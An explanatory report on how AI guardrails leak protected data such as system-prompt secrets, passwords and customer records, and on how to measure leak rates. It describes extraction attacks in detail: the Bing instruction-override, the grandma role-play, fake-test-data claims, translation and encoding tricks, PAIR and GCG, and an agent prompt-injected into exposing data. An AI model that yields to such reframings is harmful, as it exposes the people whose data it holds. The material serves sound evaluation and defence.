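# Why AI guardrails that refuse direct requests can still leak sensitive data under role-play and persuasion

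## What is being protected, and what a refusal does

An AI guardrail is any measure meant to stop an AI system from producing forbidden output. The term covers the model's training, its written instructions, filters on its inputs and outputs, and limits on the data it can access. Companies use guardrails for many purposes, such as blocking abusive language or keeping a chatbot on topic, but this section is about protecting private data. For example, a customer support assistant needs access to customer records to do its job, but it should not reveal them to the wrong person.

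In a hypothetical case, a phone company runs a support assistant, built on a language model, that can look up accounts. A stranger gives a customer's name and asks for the phone number on file. The assistant declines because it can't share other people's details. The stranger asks again, claiming the account is a dummy the company's engineers made for testing, and the assistant gives the number. The customer is real, but the assistant had no way to check the claim from the chat.

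The phone number is the protected value, the item that must not be disclosed. The stranger began with a direct request, which asks for the value without a story or justification. Then came a reframed request, which asks for the same value but adds a claim or story that makes disclosure seem allowed. The stranger used a fake-data claim, which says the value is invented, synthetic or test data. The stranger could also have used a role-play framing, a character, fiction or game whose rules appear to permit disclosure, or claimed to work for the company.

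Testers measure such failures with a leak rate, the share of unauthorised attempts in which the system discloses the protected value. A leak rate needs a stated unit, because some tests count per attempt, some per conversation and some per tester. If the stranger asks ten times in one conversation and succeeds once, the leak rate is 10% per attempt and 100% per conversation. The opposite error is over-refusal, declining a request that the rules allow, as when the customer logs in properly and still can't get their own number. Refusing every request would bring the leak rate to zero but make the assistant useless.

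### Where the data sits

A language model writes an answer using its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its context, which is all the text it can read at that moment, including instructions, conversation and retrieved records. Sensitive data can get into both.

Web text used to train language models contains secrets. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, a survey of privacy risks in language models, cite a count of about 12,000 working passwords and API keys (credentials that programs use with each other) in a single web archive from December 2024. They nevertheless think that researchers worry too much about models reciting such text. A model can usually reproduce a passage exactly only if it appeared many times in training, and they see no significant risk from passages that appeared fewer than four times. Fine-tuning concerns them more, because a company that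 trains a model further on its own small dataset, going over it repeatedly, makes memorisation much more likely.

Data in the context is easier to extract, since the model only has to copy it. The context usually starts with the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions and sometimes database credentials that developers have left there. The conversation follows, including whatever the user has typed or uploaded. Products with a memory feature add details from earlier sessions, and Mireshghallah and Li give the example of a voice assistant that says a private detail aloud in public. Many business assistants also use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database or document store and pastes the relevant passages into the context. The customer's number in the invented case entered the context this way.

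An agent is a model that can act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a database, so the data at risk includes everything its accounts can access. Mireshghallah and Li describe an incident involving the database service Supabase, in which a malicious user tricked an agent with broad database privileges into copying private data into a support ticket that the attacker could see. In this technique, called prompt injection, the attacker supplies text that leads the model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's.

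Mireshghallah and Li sorted 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 92% dealt with either memorised training data or protecting chat transcripts from providers and breaches. Another 2% dealt with leaks through context and agents. But a company deploying an assistant can do most about these leaks, because it can quickly remove a record from the context, whereas removing one from the weights generally requires more training. The rest of this report therefore focuses mainly on data in the context or within reach of an agent's tools.

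### Four kinds of guardrail

| Guardrail | What it inspects | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The whole context, including the user's story | The model, from learned habit |
| Rule in the system prompt | The whole context, including the rule and the user's story | The model, by interpreting the rule |
| Input or output filter | The user's message or the draft answer | Separate software, sometimes a second model |
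| Access control | The identity and permissions of the logged-in account | Ordinary code, applying permissions that the operator set |

A trained refusal is a model's learned habit of declining certain requests. It comes with the model, so the operator doesn't have to build it, but it is general. A model may have learned to be careful with phone numbers without learning anything about a particular phone company's customers or which employees may see their records.

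Operators fill that gap by writing a rule into the system prompt. The rule can be as specific as they like, but the model still has to apply it. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) tested how well models do this, using a fictitious company of 45,233 employees. Each prompt contained the record in question, five other employees' records and a simple policy that only the employee, their supervisor and the HR department may see an employee's data.

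Seven models, released in 2024 or at the start of 2025, correctly refused between 10% and 65% of the unauthorised requests. Not all the failures were leaks, since the grading required exact wording and GPT-4o mini failed mostly by breaking the format or inventing data. Llama 3.3's results are the most worrying, because it handled 98% of legitimate requests correctly but only 24% of unauthorised ones, which suggests that it gave the data to almost anyone who asked. Newer models may well do better, but this task was easy, as the models were given a short policy and all the facts they needed.

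Fazlija and colleagues concede that ordinary database permissions could have protected a table like theirs. They argue for teaching models about access rights because other material is harder to separate, such as an HR document that mixes office addresses with performance reviews. Withholding the whole file would block too much, but if only the restricted parts were removed, a model might infer them from the rest. They still want the model's judgement to supplement proven access controls, not replace them.

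An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter checks the draft answer before the user sees it. Either filter can use a list of forbidden words, a pattern such as nine digits in a row, or a second model that evaluates the text. Any of these might catch a phone number, but unless the filter also receives information about the user, it can't determine whether the user is entitled to that number. A strict filter will therefore also block customers who are entitled to it.

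Access control does not depend on what the user tells the assistant. The code checks who has logged in and what that account may see before any record reaches the model. In the invented case, the database would have returned nothing to the stranger, so the assistant would have had no number to reveal even if it had accepted the story about the dummy account.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, recommends security controls outside the model. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises against treating the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and against putting credentials in it. Training a model not to reveal something can work but is not guaranteed to, so OWASP prefers an independent system that inspects the output. It also says authorisation decisions "must not be delegated to the LLM", because they have to be predictable and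 auditable.

### How a model learns to refuse

After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably refuse requests. Developers add refusal behavior later, usually with a mix of methods.

In the simplest method, developers collect requests together with the answers they want, including polite refusals, and train the model to produce similar answers. In a second method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and developers use the ratings to build a reward function, a formula that scores new answers roughly as the raters would. Further training makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. A variant replaces the human raters with another AI model, which is cheaper and allows many more ratings.

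Developers can also train a model to follow a written policy, such as OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025). It ranks instructions by authority, placing OpenAI's hard rules above instructions from a product's developer, and the developer's instructions generally above the user's. In deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason about the relevant policy text before it answers, whereas the other methods leave it to infer the policy from examples and scores.

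This ranking puts the phone company's rule above the stranger's request. But the stranger claimed that the number belonged to no customer, rather than asking the assistant to break the rule, and a ranking of instructions can't establish whether that claim is true.

These methods make a model tend to decline requests that resemble the ones in its training. They don't give it a list of protected values or a way to verify who is asking. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully follow the policy, partly because no training process can cover every situation in real use. It adds that deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution.

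### Three cases from 2023

Public examples of reframed requests appeared almost as soon as large companies released chatbots. Three are still often cited, and people tend to remember them as worse leaks than they were.

Microsoft unveiled its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got it to print its system prompt by telling it to disregard its earlier instructions and copy out the text at the top. A day later another student, Marvin von Hagen, got the same text by posing as a developer at OpenAI, whose technology powered the bot. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack [Updated]* (2023), the match between the two results suggested that the bot had not made the text up, and Microsoft confirmed the following week that it was genuine. Liu's original wording stopped working within days, but he soon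 found another that worked.

The instructions already told the bot to decline requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent", a line Willison (2023) reproduced on his blog. As Ars Technica explained, the model handled the entire conversation as a single document, so the rule and the attempts to get round it were parts of the same text. The leak did little harm because it revealed a code name and a page of rules, but a password in the same place would have been just as exposed.

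The "grandmother" trick spread in June 2023. A Twitter user asked ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother whose bedtime routine involved Windows licence keys, and the chatbot replied with condolences and several keys. A direct request would have had little success, according to TechSpot. Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT ‘grandma exploit’ gives users free keys for Windows 11*, reported that a similar approach seemed to work on Google's Bard, and that OpenAI had since closed this particular loophole.

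However, ChatGPT did not reveal a secret. In *ChatGPT, Google Bard Shares Generic Windows 11, Windows 10 Pro Keys (Updated)*, Hill identified the keys as generic ones that Microsoft publishes on its website and that do not activate Windows. ChatGPT was repeating public text from its training. The episode is fair anecdotal evidence that a role-play framing can get past a trained refusal, but it provides no evidence about customer records.

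The third case concerned NeMo Guardrails, a free toolkit that the chipmaker NVIDIA released in April 2023 for putting rules and filters around language models. The security firm Robust Intelligence, which sold a rival product, tested version 0.1.0. The firm's *NeMo Guardrails Early Look* (2023) describes how its researchers got a bot meant to discuss only a US jobs report to talk about the Franco-Prussian War. The press paid more attention to a second experiment. The Financial Times' *Nvidia’s AI software tricked into leaking data* (2023) reported the result as a release of personally identifiable information from a database and did not mention that the researchers had made the data up.

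Robust Intelligence created a fake employee table in which one column stood in for social security numbers. The researchers gave that column a meaningless name to avoid triggering any learned behavior the model had around personal data. The experiment therefore tested output filters rather than trained refusals, and the researchers had to write the filters themselves because NVIDIA's toolkit did not include one for personal data.

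Their first filter checked the answer for the column's name, but a request to rewrite certain characters defeated it. The second checked for nine-digit numbers in the usual format. An altered answer got through, though the number was garbled and included three digits from a different employee. The third used a language model to judge whether the answer gave away any part of an employee's number, but it missed a reply containing the correct last four digits. The researchers admitted that they were new to the toolkit and that better filters were possible. They also expected the problem to grow, because a more capable model would follow an attacker's encoding instructions with fewer mistakes.

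NVIDIA replied that the toolkit was a starting point for developers and that it had fixed one of the root causes. The software has since changed, and Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the documentation for a current commercial version, lists rules for detecting sensitive data and checks on agents' tool calls. In 2023, Robust Intelligence advised spending less effort on filters and either removing personal data from the chatbot's knowledge base or cutting off the chatbot's access to that data.

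## Testing whether a refusal holds, and how often it has held

The cases from 2023 show that refusals can fail, but a transcript of one successful attack doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a refusal needs to know the leak rate, the share of attempts that expose protected data. To measure it, a tester has to know what the protected value is and who is allowed to have it, and then count every attempt, including those that leak nothing. Researchers have now run such tests on several hundred models. Their results range from no leaks at all to leaks in more than nine attempts out of ten, and much of that variation comes from how they built the tests.

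### Setting up the test

Suppose the phone company wants to test its support assistant before launch. The tester first puts a unique, harmless value in the assistant's context, such as the number of an invented customer. If the assistant reveals that number, it must have come from the context, because it appears nowhere else. This avoids the confusion over the "grandmother" keys, where ChatGPT was repeating public text.

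Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, planted a random string of 16 letters and digits. Their attacker was an AI agent, so they blanked out the string in everything the agent read back to keep it from carrying the answer into the next conversation. A random string is easy to score, but a model may be less likely to reveal a medical record than a meaningless code. The researchers say their results don't extend to real personal data. The phone company should therefore plant an invented number in the same format as its real ones.

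The disclosure rule comes next and should state who may see the value and on what condition, in the exact words the company will use in production. If nobody has told the assistant who may see phone numbers, the test measures only the refusal it learned in training.

The tester then writes requests in pairs, one from someone entitled to the value and one from someone who isn't. The authorised requests test for over-refusal. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), for example, a policy barred an agent that drafts product offers from passing on a fictional customer's age, gender, income bracket or occupation. In a separate control, the policy allowed the agent to translate income into a product tier, and the agent passed all 30 runs.

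A test should present each unauthorised request in several framings, starting with the direct request as a baseline. An operator can learn very little from the baseline alone. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) put five increasingly forceful direct requests to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, for each of four secrets. The models refused all 160 requests.

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) measured how the framing of a task affects whether models disclose personal data. It used legal and medical documents filled with invented personal data and paired each document with one of six tasks. On average, the models disclosed the data in 14.9% of attempts when the task looked like a database query, and in 93.9% when the task was to paraphrase a patient's record. For GPT-5, a 2025 model, the rate rose from 0.0% to 93.4%. A doctor who asks for a paraphrase may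 be entitled to read the record, so these figures aren't leak rates for a deployed assistant. But a test that used only the database query would have missed GPT-5's disclosures in the paraphrasing task.

Testers should also change only one thing at a time when they compare languages. The *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, a Singapore government agency, describes a large testing event. It compares an English request that failed with a Khmer request that succeeded against the same app, but the English message asked for hints, while the Khmer one posed as a language lesson. IMDA concedes that the framing may have helped, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of Khmer. *CredLeakBench* (2026), which tests whether agents give away login details, controlled its comparison more strictly. It gave all seven models identical tools and generated the scenarios with fixed random seeds, so every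 model faced the same situations.

Finally, the tester repeats each attempt. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same message can get a refusal on one attempt and the phone number on the next. IMDA advises developers to run each prompt many times, with small changes in wording, encoding and language, and not to take one refusal as evidence of security.

### Scoring for the value instead of the refusal

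Scoring a test by whether the assistant declined can give badly wrong results, as Lee and Lee (2026) of the Korea Trade Network found in *Subjects, Not Authors*. They gave nine model configurations a trade document containing protected details, along with a written policy on those details. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and a small open model, Qwen3 8B. The researchers ran 20 adversarial tasks five times on each configuration and counted 895 of the 900 attempts, because a different model had answered one of the tasks.

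A protected value appeared in the final answer in 52 attempts, or 5.8%. In 27 of those, the model refused the request but quoted the value in its refusal. Such a refusal might read, "I'm afraid I can't confirm that her number is 555-0142." If the researchers had counted every refusal as a success, they would have reported only 25 leaks, or 2.8%.

Most of the leaks came from a few of the nine configurations, and three never leaked. The total is also less stable than it looks. An earlier version of the paper reported 39 leaks in 900 attempts, 24 of which were refusals. The researchers then found that stray material, such as an account's email address, had entered some models' context. They cleaned up the environment, replaced one configuration and reran everything, and the number of leaks rose to 52.

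So the scorer has to search for the value itself. Searching for an exact match is the minimum, but it misses a lot. The phone number might come out backwards, with spaces between the digits, spelled in words, or as the first letters of a poem. Or only part of it might come out, like the four correct digits that got past Robust Intelligence's third filter. A better scorer strips spaces and punctuation, ignores capitalisation, and looks for reversed copies, common encodings and fragments above a set length. *The Claws in Plain Sight* searched for normalised copies in this way.

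A second model can look for paraphrases. Deniz and colleagues scored every response with both exact matching and a model acting as judge. The two methods ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, but each detected leaks the other missed. The judge detected Claude 4.5 disclosing personal data in a different format. Exact matching detected some Qwen 3.5 models writing the data into their visible reasoning before refusing in the final answer. It seems sensible to run both and have a person read the cases where they disagree.

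The search must also cover everything the model outputs, from start to finish. For an agent, that includes the arguments it passes to its tools, because it can email the phone number to a stranger without showing it in the chat. In an experiment reported in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a small Qwen model disclosed a password in 388 of 8,064 outputs before further training. In 170 of those 388 outputs, the password came after the first token (the first word or piece of a word), so checking only the first token would have missed 44% of the leaks.

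Even a thorough search can miss a leak, because a model can give away information without writing the value. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) tested this by giving models a secret word, telling them not to reveal it and having them write stories. The word never appeared in any story, yet many frontier models leaked more than 20% of their secret words through what they wrote about. When the models wrote very short jokes, they gave away almost nothing.

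*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes an indirect attack. The attacker asks a model that holds a PIN for a list of random numbers, then calculates how likely that list would be under each possible PIN. These are laboratory attacks, and a caller with a story about a test account is a more pressing problem for the phone company. But a string search can only check for copies of the secret, so it would miss this kind of leak.

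### PasswordEval

*Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, August 2025) introduced PasswordEval, a test that follows most of the steps above and gives unusually clear numbers. The researchers had GPT-4o write 500 scenarios, each with a system prompt that contains a short piece of confidential information and a password. The model being tested must give the information to anyone who supplies the password, refuse everyone else, and never reveal the password itself. Each scenario comes with two requests, one with the correct password and one with a wrong password or none.

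Accuracy is measured as correct withholding and correct disclosure. Correct withholding is the share of unauthorised requests in which neither the information nor the password appears in the output. Correct disclosure is the share of authorised requests in which the information does appear. Both rely on exact matches. The researchers added examples of the desired behaviour to the context, mainly because the GPT models otherwise refused too many authorised users, so the results may be somewhat better than an operator would get from a rule without examples.

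They then repeated the test with reframed requests. In the main one, a fixed template, they told the model that it always fulfils requests, that the task no longer needed passwords, and that the question was hypothetical, educational and fictional. They also tried PAIR, a method in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request using feedback on how well each version worked.

| Model (2024–25) | Withheld: direct request | Withheld: template | Withheld: PAIR | Disclosed to authorised user: direct request | Disclosed to authorised user: template |
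|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 3B | 87.6% | 36.2% | 76.2% | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 99.4% | 50.6% | 92.0% | 58.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 63.4% | 22.4% | 30.0% | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 85.8% | 11.8% | 30.2% | 88.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen-3 14B | 94.4% | 15.0% | 75.6% | 92.6% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 83.0% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 83.4% | 37.8% |
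| o4-mini | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 82.4% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 87.8% | 79.6% | 87.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40.4% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 97.8% | 97.6% | 95.4% | 96.0% |

On direct requests, every OpenAI and Google model withheld correctly at least 99.8% of the time. A buyer who saw only these results would have had no reason to prefer one of those models over another. Under the template, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of correct withholding fell from 100% to 40.4%, so it leaked in 59.6% of attempts. Qwen-3 14B's rate fell from 94.4% to 15%.

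GPT-4o stayed at 100%, but partly because it also refused more users who had the right password. Its rate of correct disclosure to them fell from 83.4% to 37.8%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trained its models to refuse anything that resembles a known attack. This over-refusal may not matter much, since few genuine customers would put their password inside a page of text about ignoring the rules. The 83.4% on direct requests is more troubling, because it means GPT-4o turned away about one in six legitimate users who did nothing odd. In one example, it refused a user who gave the correct phrase but introduced it by saying they believed it was right. Only o3 did well on both tests, and it served 90.2% of authorised users with or without the template.

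PAIR did less damage than the template to the LLaMA and Qwen models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and slightly more to the other six, by about eight percentage points at most. These results probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because the researchers developed the rewritten requests against LLaMA-3 8B and then reused them on the other models, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the assistant they were targeting. The results for a third method, GCG, which appends a string of optimised near-gibberish to the request, probably understate the risk for the same reason. The researchers optimised the string on LLaMA-3 3B, and it barely changed correct withholding on the commercial models.

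The unauthorised failures also included leaks of the password, which are easy to overlook. When asked directly, Qwen-3 4B disclosed the confidential information in 1.6% of attempts but the password in 36%. Anyone who has the password can later request the information as an authorised user.

Letting models reason before answering did not help much. Qwen-3 14B's correct disclosure improved from 88.6% to 91.6%, while Qwen-3 8B scored more than seven points lower and leaked the password more often. In a harder version, users had to supply between two and ten passwords in order, and unauthorised users got exactly one wrong. Performance generally fell as the number of passwords grew, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still did well.

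Reasoning created another place for passwords to leak. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never disclosed anything in its answers to direct requests, but it often wrote the password in the reasoning summaries that Google's interface returns to developers. In a typical case, the model restates the rule, writes out the password the user has failed to provide, and then politely declines. The refusal is correct, but an app that shows users the model's "thinking" would have displayed the password just above it. The researchers could not check the reasoning of OpenAI's models because OpenAI did not expose it. A later project, *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026), reused PasswordEval and scored the reasoning and the final answer separately, which seems the right approach for any product that shows both.

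### Results on 2026 models

All twelve models in PasswordEval are now old. The broadest recent evidence comes from Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, who took the whole catalogue of OpenRouter, a service that sells access to models from many companies, as of 6 October 2026. Removing duplicates left 363 entries. Each model received the same system prompt, which contained a secret code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An attacking agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the code.

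The agent got the exact code at least once from 296 of the 363 models. Seventeen of the others could not take part, for instance because they produced only audio, so the agent succeeded with about 86% of the models that could answer. Most revealed the code quickly. A single message asking for a French translation of the instructions was enough for 116 models, even though the rule specifically forbade revealing the code through translation. A request to rewrite the instructions in simpler English worked on another 67.

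Fifty models never revealed the code, among them Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In the last stage of the campaign, the agent held roughly 2,700 conversations, almost all with these models, and extracted only one more code, from a model that is not counted among the fifty. This is evidence that secrets are much harder to extract from the leading companies' newest models than from their models of a year or two ago. Newer models were not always more resistant, though. GPT-5 never revealed the code, but its successors GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 did, and the fifty also include Hermes 3 405B, an old open model.

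GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3 and o4-mini also revealed the code. These four models had correctly withheld the secret in 100% of PasswordEval's attempts under the template. The two tests used different rules and secrets, so this isn't a strict replication, but it shows that a perfect score against one template can guarantee little.

The 296 models each leaked at least once, but that count can't be converted into a leak rate per attempt. The researchers removed a model from the queue as soon as it leaked and did not repeat attempts systematically, so a model that fails once in a hundred tries is counted the same as one that always fails. French has the most captures because they tried it first, and they caution against reading it as the most effective language. They also scored only exact copies, so a model that leaked half the code, or all of it backwards, was counted as not leaking.

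Lee and Lee repeated each task, which supplies a little of the missing evidence. They tested a mix of models, nearly all current in September 2026. Three of their nine configurations had no leaks, and the other six had some. Together, the two tests suggest that a careful buyer can find a model that rarely leaks a short secret to a stranger in a chat, but neither establishes a specific low leak rate.

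### The Singapore challenge

Templates and attacking agents are poor substitutes for people, who notice odd phrasing and know how officials talk in their own country. In January 2026, IMDA brought more than 80 testers from 14 countries to Singapore, with backgrounds ranging from cybersecurity to linguistics. They had three hours to extract hidden values from seven simulated apps, both in English and in a language of their own country, such as Thai or Khmer. The apps ran on two non-frontier models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and SEA-LION v4, a version of Gemma from the research programme AI Singapore.

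IMDA sorted the attacks into four types and calculated success rates per attempt.

| Type of attack | What the tester exploited | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic asymmetry | Weaker recognition of intent in some languages or phrasings | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Token sensitivity | Misspellings, encodings and unusual character sequences | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Social and cultural bypasses | Politeness, formality and claims of authority | 37.56% | 26.26% |
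| Instructional displacement | A technical task or changed situation that seems to require disclosure | 46.28% | 47.25% |

Every tester extracted at least one value in each language, but only six solved all the tasks in both halves.

The largest language gap is in token sensitivity, where the success rate more than doubled outside English. IMDA concludes that English safeguards do not carry over to other languages. The figures for encoding tricks support this, but those for two other techniques do not. Instructional displacement worked about equally well in English and the regional languages, and social and cultural bypasses worked less well in the regional languages, even though they were meant to exploit local custom.

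Some of the commentary in IMDA's report is hard to reconcile with the figures. IMDA writes that the English apps effectively identified the intent behind linguistic attacks, but those attacks succeeded 48% of the time. It also says the apps consistently put their safety rules first when faced with instructional displacement, which succeeded 46% of the time. The report doesn't give the number of attempts behind each percentage, so readers can't calculate the margin of error. The figures are safer to use than the commentary, but they should be treated as rough.

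IMDA's 46% probably mixes persuasion with ordinary hacking, because four of the seven apps had flaws in the surrounding software and IMDA lists instructional displacement among the successful methods for all four. AI-Coder ran users' code with access to its host machine, AI-Researcher could fetch pages from private internal addresses, Genie-MCP checked file paths inadequately, and an invoice processor followed instructions hidden in an image. In some of these apps, even a model with perfect judgement would have been a weak defence. Another app, BabyGPT, was one of the easy ones. Its system prompt said that security was no concern and that it could trust its user completely, so it was arguably following instructions when it disclosed its secret phrase.

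GPT101 most closely resembles the phone company's situation. It had a rule against disclosure, a keyword filter and a second model monitoring the conversation, but testers still bypassed these defenses by changing the language or the encoding. The Vending Machine app tested a related weakness. Testers had to persuade it to sell a drink for less than the real price, and they succeeded by claiming that a promotion had started.

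One tester needed 58 attempts to extract a value in English but only one in Khmer, using the same vague question about what the assistant knew. If the chance in Khmer had also been about 1 in 58, the probability of succeeding on the first attempt would have been less than 2%. However, IMDA selected this case from the sessions of more than 80 people, and a coincidence of this size is quite likely among that many sessions. IMDA also reproduces a Khmer conversation in which the same question failed to extract the hidden value from BabyGPT, followed by one with a different value in which it worked. The agency suggests that the characters in the value made the difference, but with only one run of each, chance explains the results just as well.

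### What a run of refusals proves

Suppose the phone company's tester makes 300 unauthorised attempts and finds no leaks. Assume for now that every attempt has the same chance *p* of leaking and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another. The chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 1%. If the true leak rate were higher, a test of this size would find at least one leak more than 95% of the time. The tester can therefore report a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the leak rate, but can't report that the rate is zero.

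When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. For GPT-4o's 500 clean results in PasswordEval, that bound is 0.6%. Lee and Lee found no violations in the 105 cases of their main experiment, which used tool outputs, and they report a rate below roughly 3.5%, using a slightly more cautious formula.

An upper bound of 1% per attempt can still leave a leak almost certain if an attacker keeps trying. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one leak in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. At 0.1%, the attacker needs 5,000 attempts for the same odds, which is too many to make by hand but easy to automate with a script.

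*The Great Pretender* (2026) distinguishes between counting an attack as successful if at least one attempt works and counting it only if every attempt works. If each of five attempts has a 50% chance of working, the first measure gives a success rate of 97% and the second gives 3%. The first is the right measure for a protected value such as a phone number, because one successful attempt is enough to reveal it.

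Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some requests work much better than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) accounts for this by giving each request its own success rate, averaging θ. If the attacker picks a new request at random each time, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ, the same formula as before. If the attacker picks one request and repeats it, the chance rises far more slowly. The probability that every attempt fails then shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*⁻ᵅ, where α is small if most requests hardly ever work.

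Suppose one framing in ten leaks the phone number 10% of the time and the other nine never do. The average leak rate is then 1%. An attacker who picks a framing at random for each of 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of getting the number at least once. An attacker who picks one framing at random and repeats it 500 times has only a 10% chance, because nine of the ten framings never leak.

The phone company's tester can make the same mistake. If the 300 clean attempts were ten prompts repeated 30 times each, they are strong evidence about those ten prompts but very weak evidence about an eleventh. The small Qwen model that leaked its password 388 times in 8,064 outputs did not leak it in another 8,064 after training. But those outputs were four samples from each of 2,016 combinations of password and prompt, and the researchers rightly decline to call the probability zero. A cautious tester would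 put the number of distinct prompts into the shortcut instead of the number of attempts.

Attackers also learn as they go, so a 58th message, written after learning from 57 refusals, may have better odds than the first. Within one conversation, each reply becomes part of the context and can make the next disclosure more or less likely. A company may also spot an attack and block it, as happened within days to Kevin Liu's first trick on Bing. The number of attempts behind the Singapore rates depends partly on how quickly testers succeeded, because a tester who has found a value has little reason to keep attacking that app.

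This is a reason for the phone company to try many different requests before repeating any one of them many times. If it can make 3,000 attempts, running 600 differently worded requests five times each is likely to uncover more weaknesses than running ten requests 300 times each. Once a request has caused a leak, the company should repeat it to find out how often it works. It should record the model's version, the exact rule, the languages, the scoring method and the unit of counting with the results, and run the test again whenever any of these changes.

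## Why a refusal can depend on how the request is put

In PasswordEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld the secret from every unauthorised user who asked directly, but from only 40% of those who put the request in a template. The model, the secret and the rule stayed the same, so the wording made the difference. Some researchers have tried to explain this by studying how developers train models, and others by measuring what happens inside a model as it reads a request. Most studied requests for harmful content, such as instructions for making weapons, and only some of their findings apply to requests for private data such as a customer's phone number.

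### Two causes in training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes that researchers still use to explain these failures.

One reason is known as competing objectives. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These goals usually agree, but an attacker looks for a request where refusing would mean breaking an instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way.

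The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider variety of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and carry out a kind of request that never appeared among the examples it learned to refuse.

Suppose the phone company's assistant has a customer's number in its context and a stranger wants it. The stranger could exploit competing objectives by asking for an ordinary task that would normally include the number, such as a summary of the account. Training rewarded complete summaries, and a summary without the number would be incomplete. The SSP-Bench results fit this explanation, since GPT-5 disclosed personal data when paraphrasing a record but not when the task looked like a database query. The stranger could exploit mismatched generalisation by writing the request in a language or an encoding that was rare in the safety training. The assistant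 can still read the request, but it looks unlike the ones the assistant learned to decline.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. In one test of competing objectives, they told GPT-4 to open its answer with enthusiastic agreement, and it complied with 22% of the requests. When they asked for a neutral greeting instead, it complied with 6%. In another test, they banned the usual phrases of a refusal, which raised compliance to 25%, while reversing those rules brought it to zero. With 32 requests, 22% is only seven requests, so the exact figures mean little. The controls still show that an odd instruction about style was not enough by itself to produce the higher compliance.

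To test mismatched generalisation, the researchers wrote the requests in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, complied with 3%, mainly because it couldn't understand the encoded text.

Combining several techniques worked far better than any simple one, with compliance reaching 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. For each of the 32 requests, at least one technique succeeded on each model. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea by hypothesizing that a model can resist several framings separately but fail when an attacker combines them.

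Claude v1.3 resisted role-play. Three of the four popular role-play prompts never worked on it, and the fourth worked on 9% of requests, according to the paper's table (the text gives zero for all four). Claude also refused a harmless request when it came inside these prompts, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the format. Refusing the format did not protect it against the other techniques.

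Wei and colleagues argued that larger models alone would not solve either problem. The training objective behind early OpenAI models rewarded answers that people liked but also penalised the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, which built in a trade-off with safety. Safety training also has to cover more kinds of request as models become more capable. Refusals have improved a lot since then, as shown by the fifty models that kept their secret code in Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' 2026 test. This doesn't refute the argument, because developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models.

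### The past-tense study

An encoded request is unusual enough that a safety team might have overlooked it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, tried a much smaller change. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each of 100 harmful requests as a question about how people did the thing in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings per request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any of the answers harmful.

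| Model (2023–24) | Direct request | Past tense, 20 tries | Future tense, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
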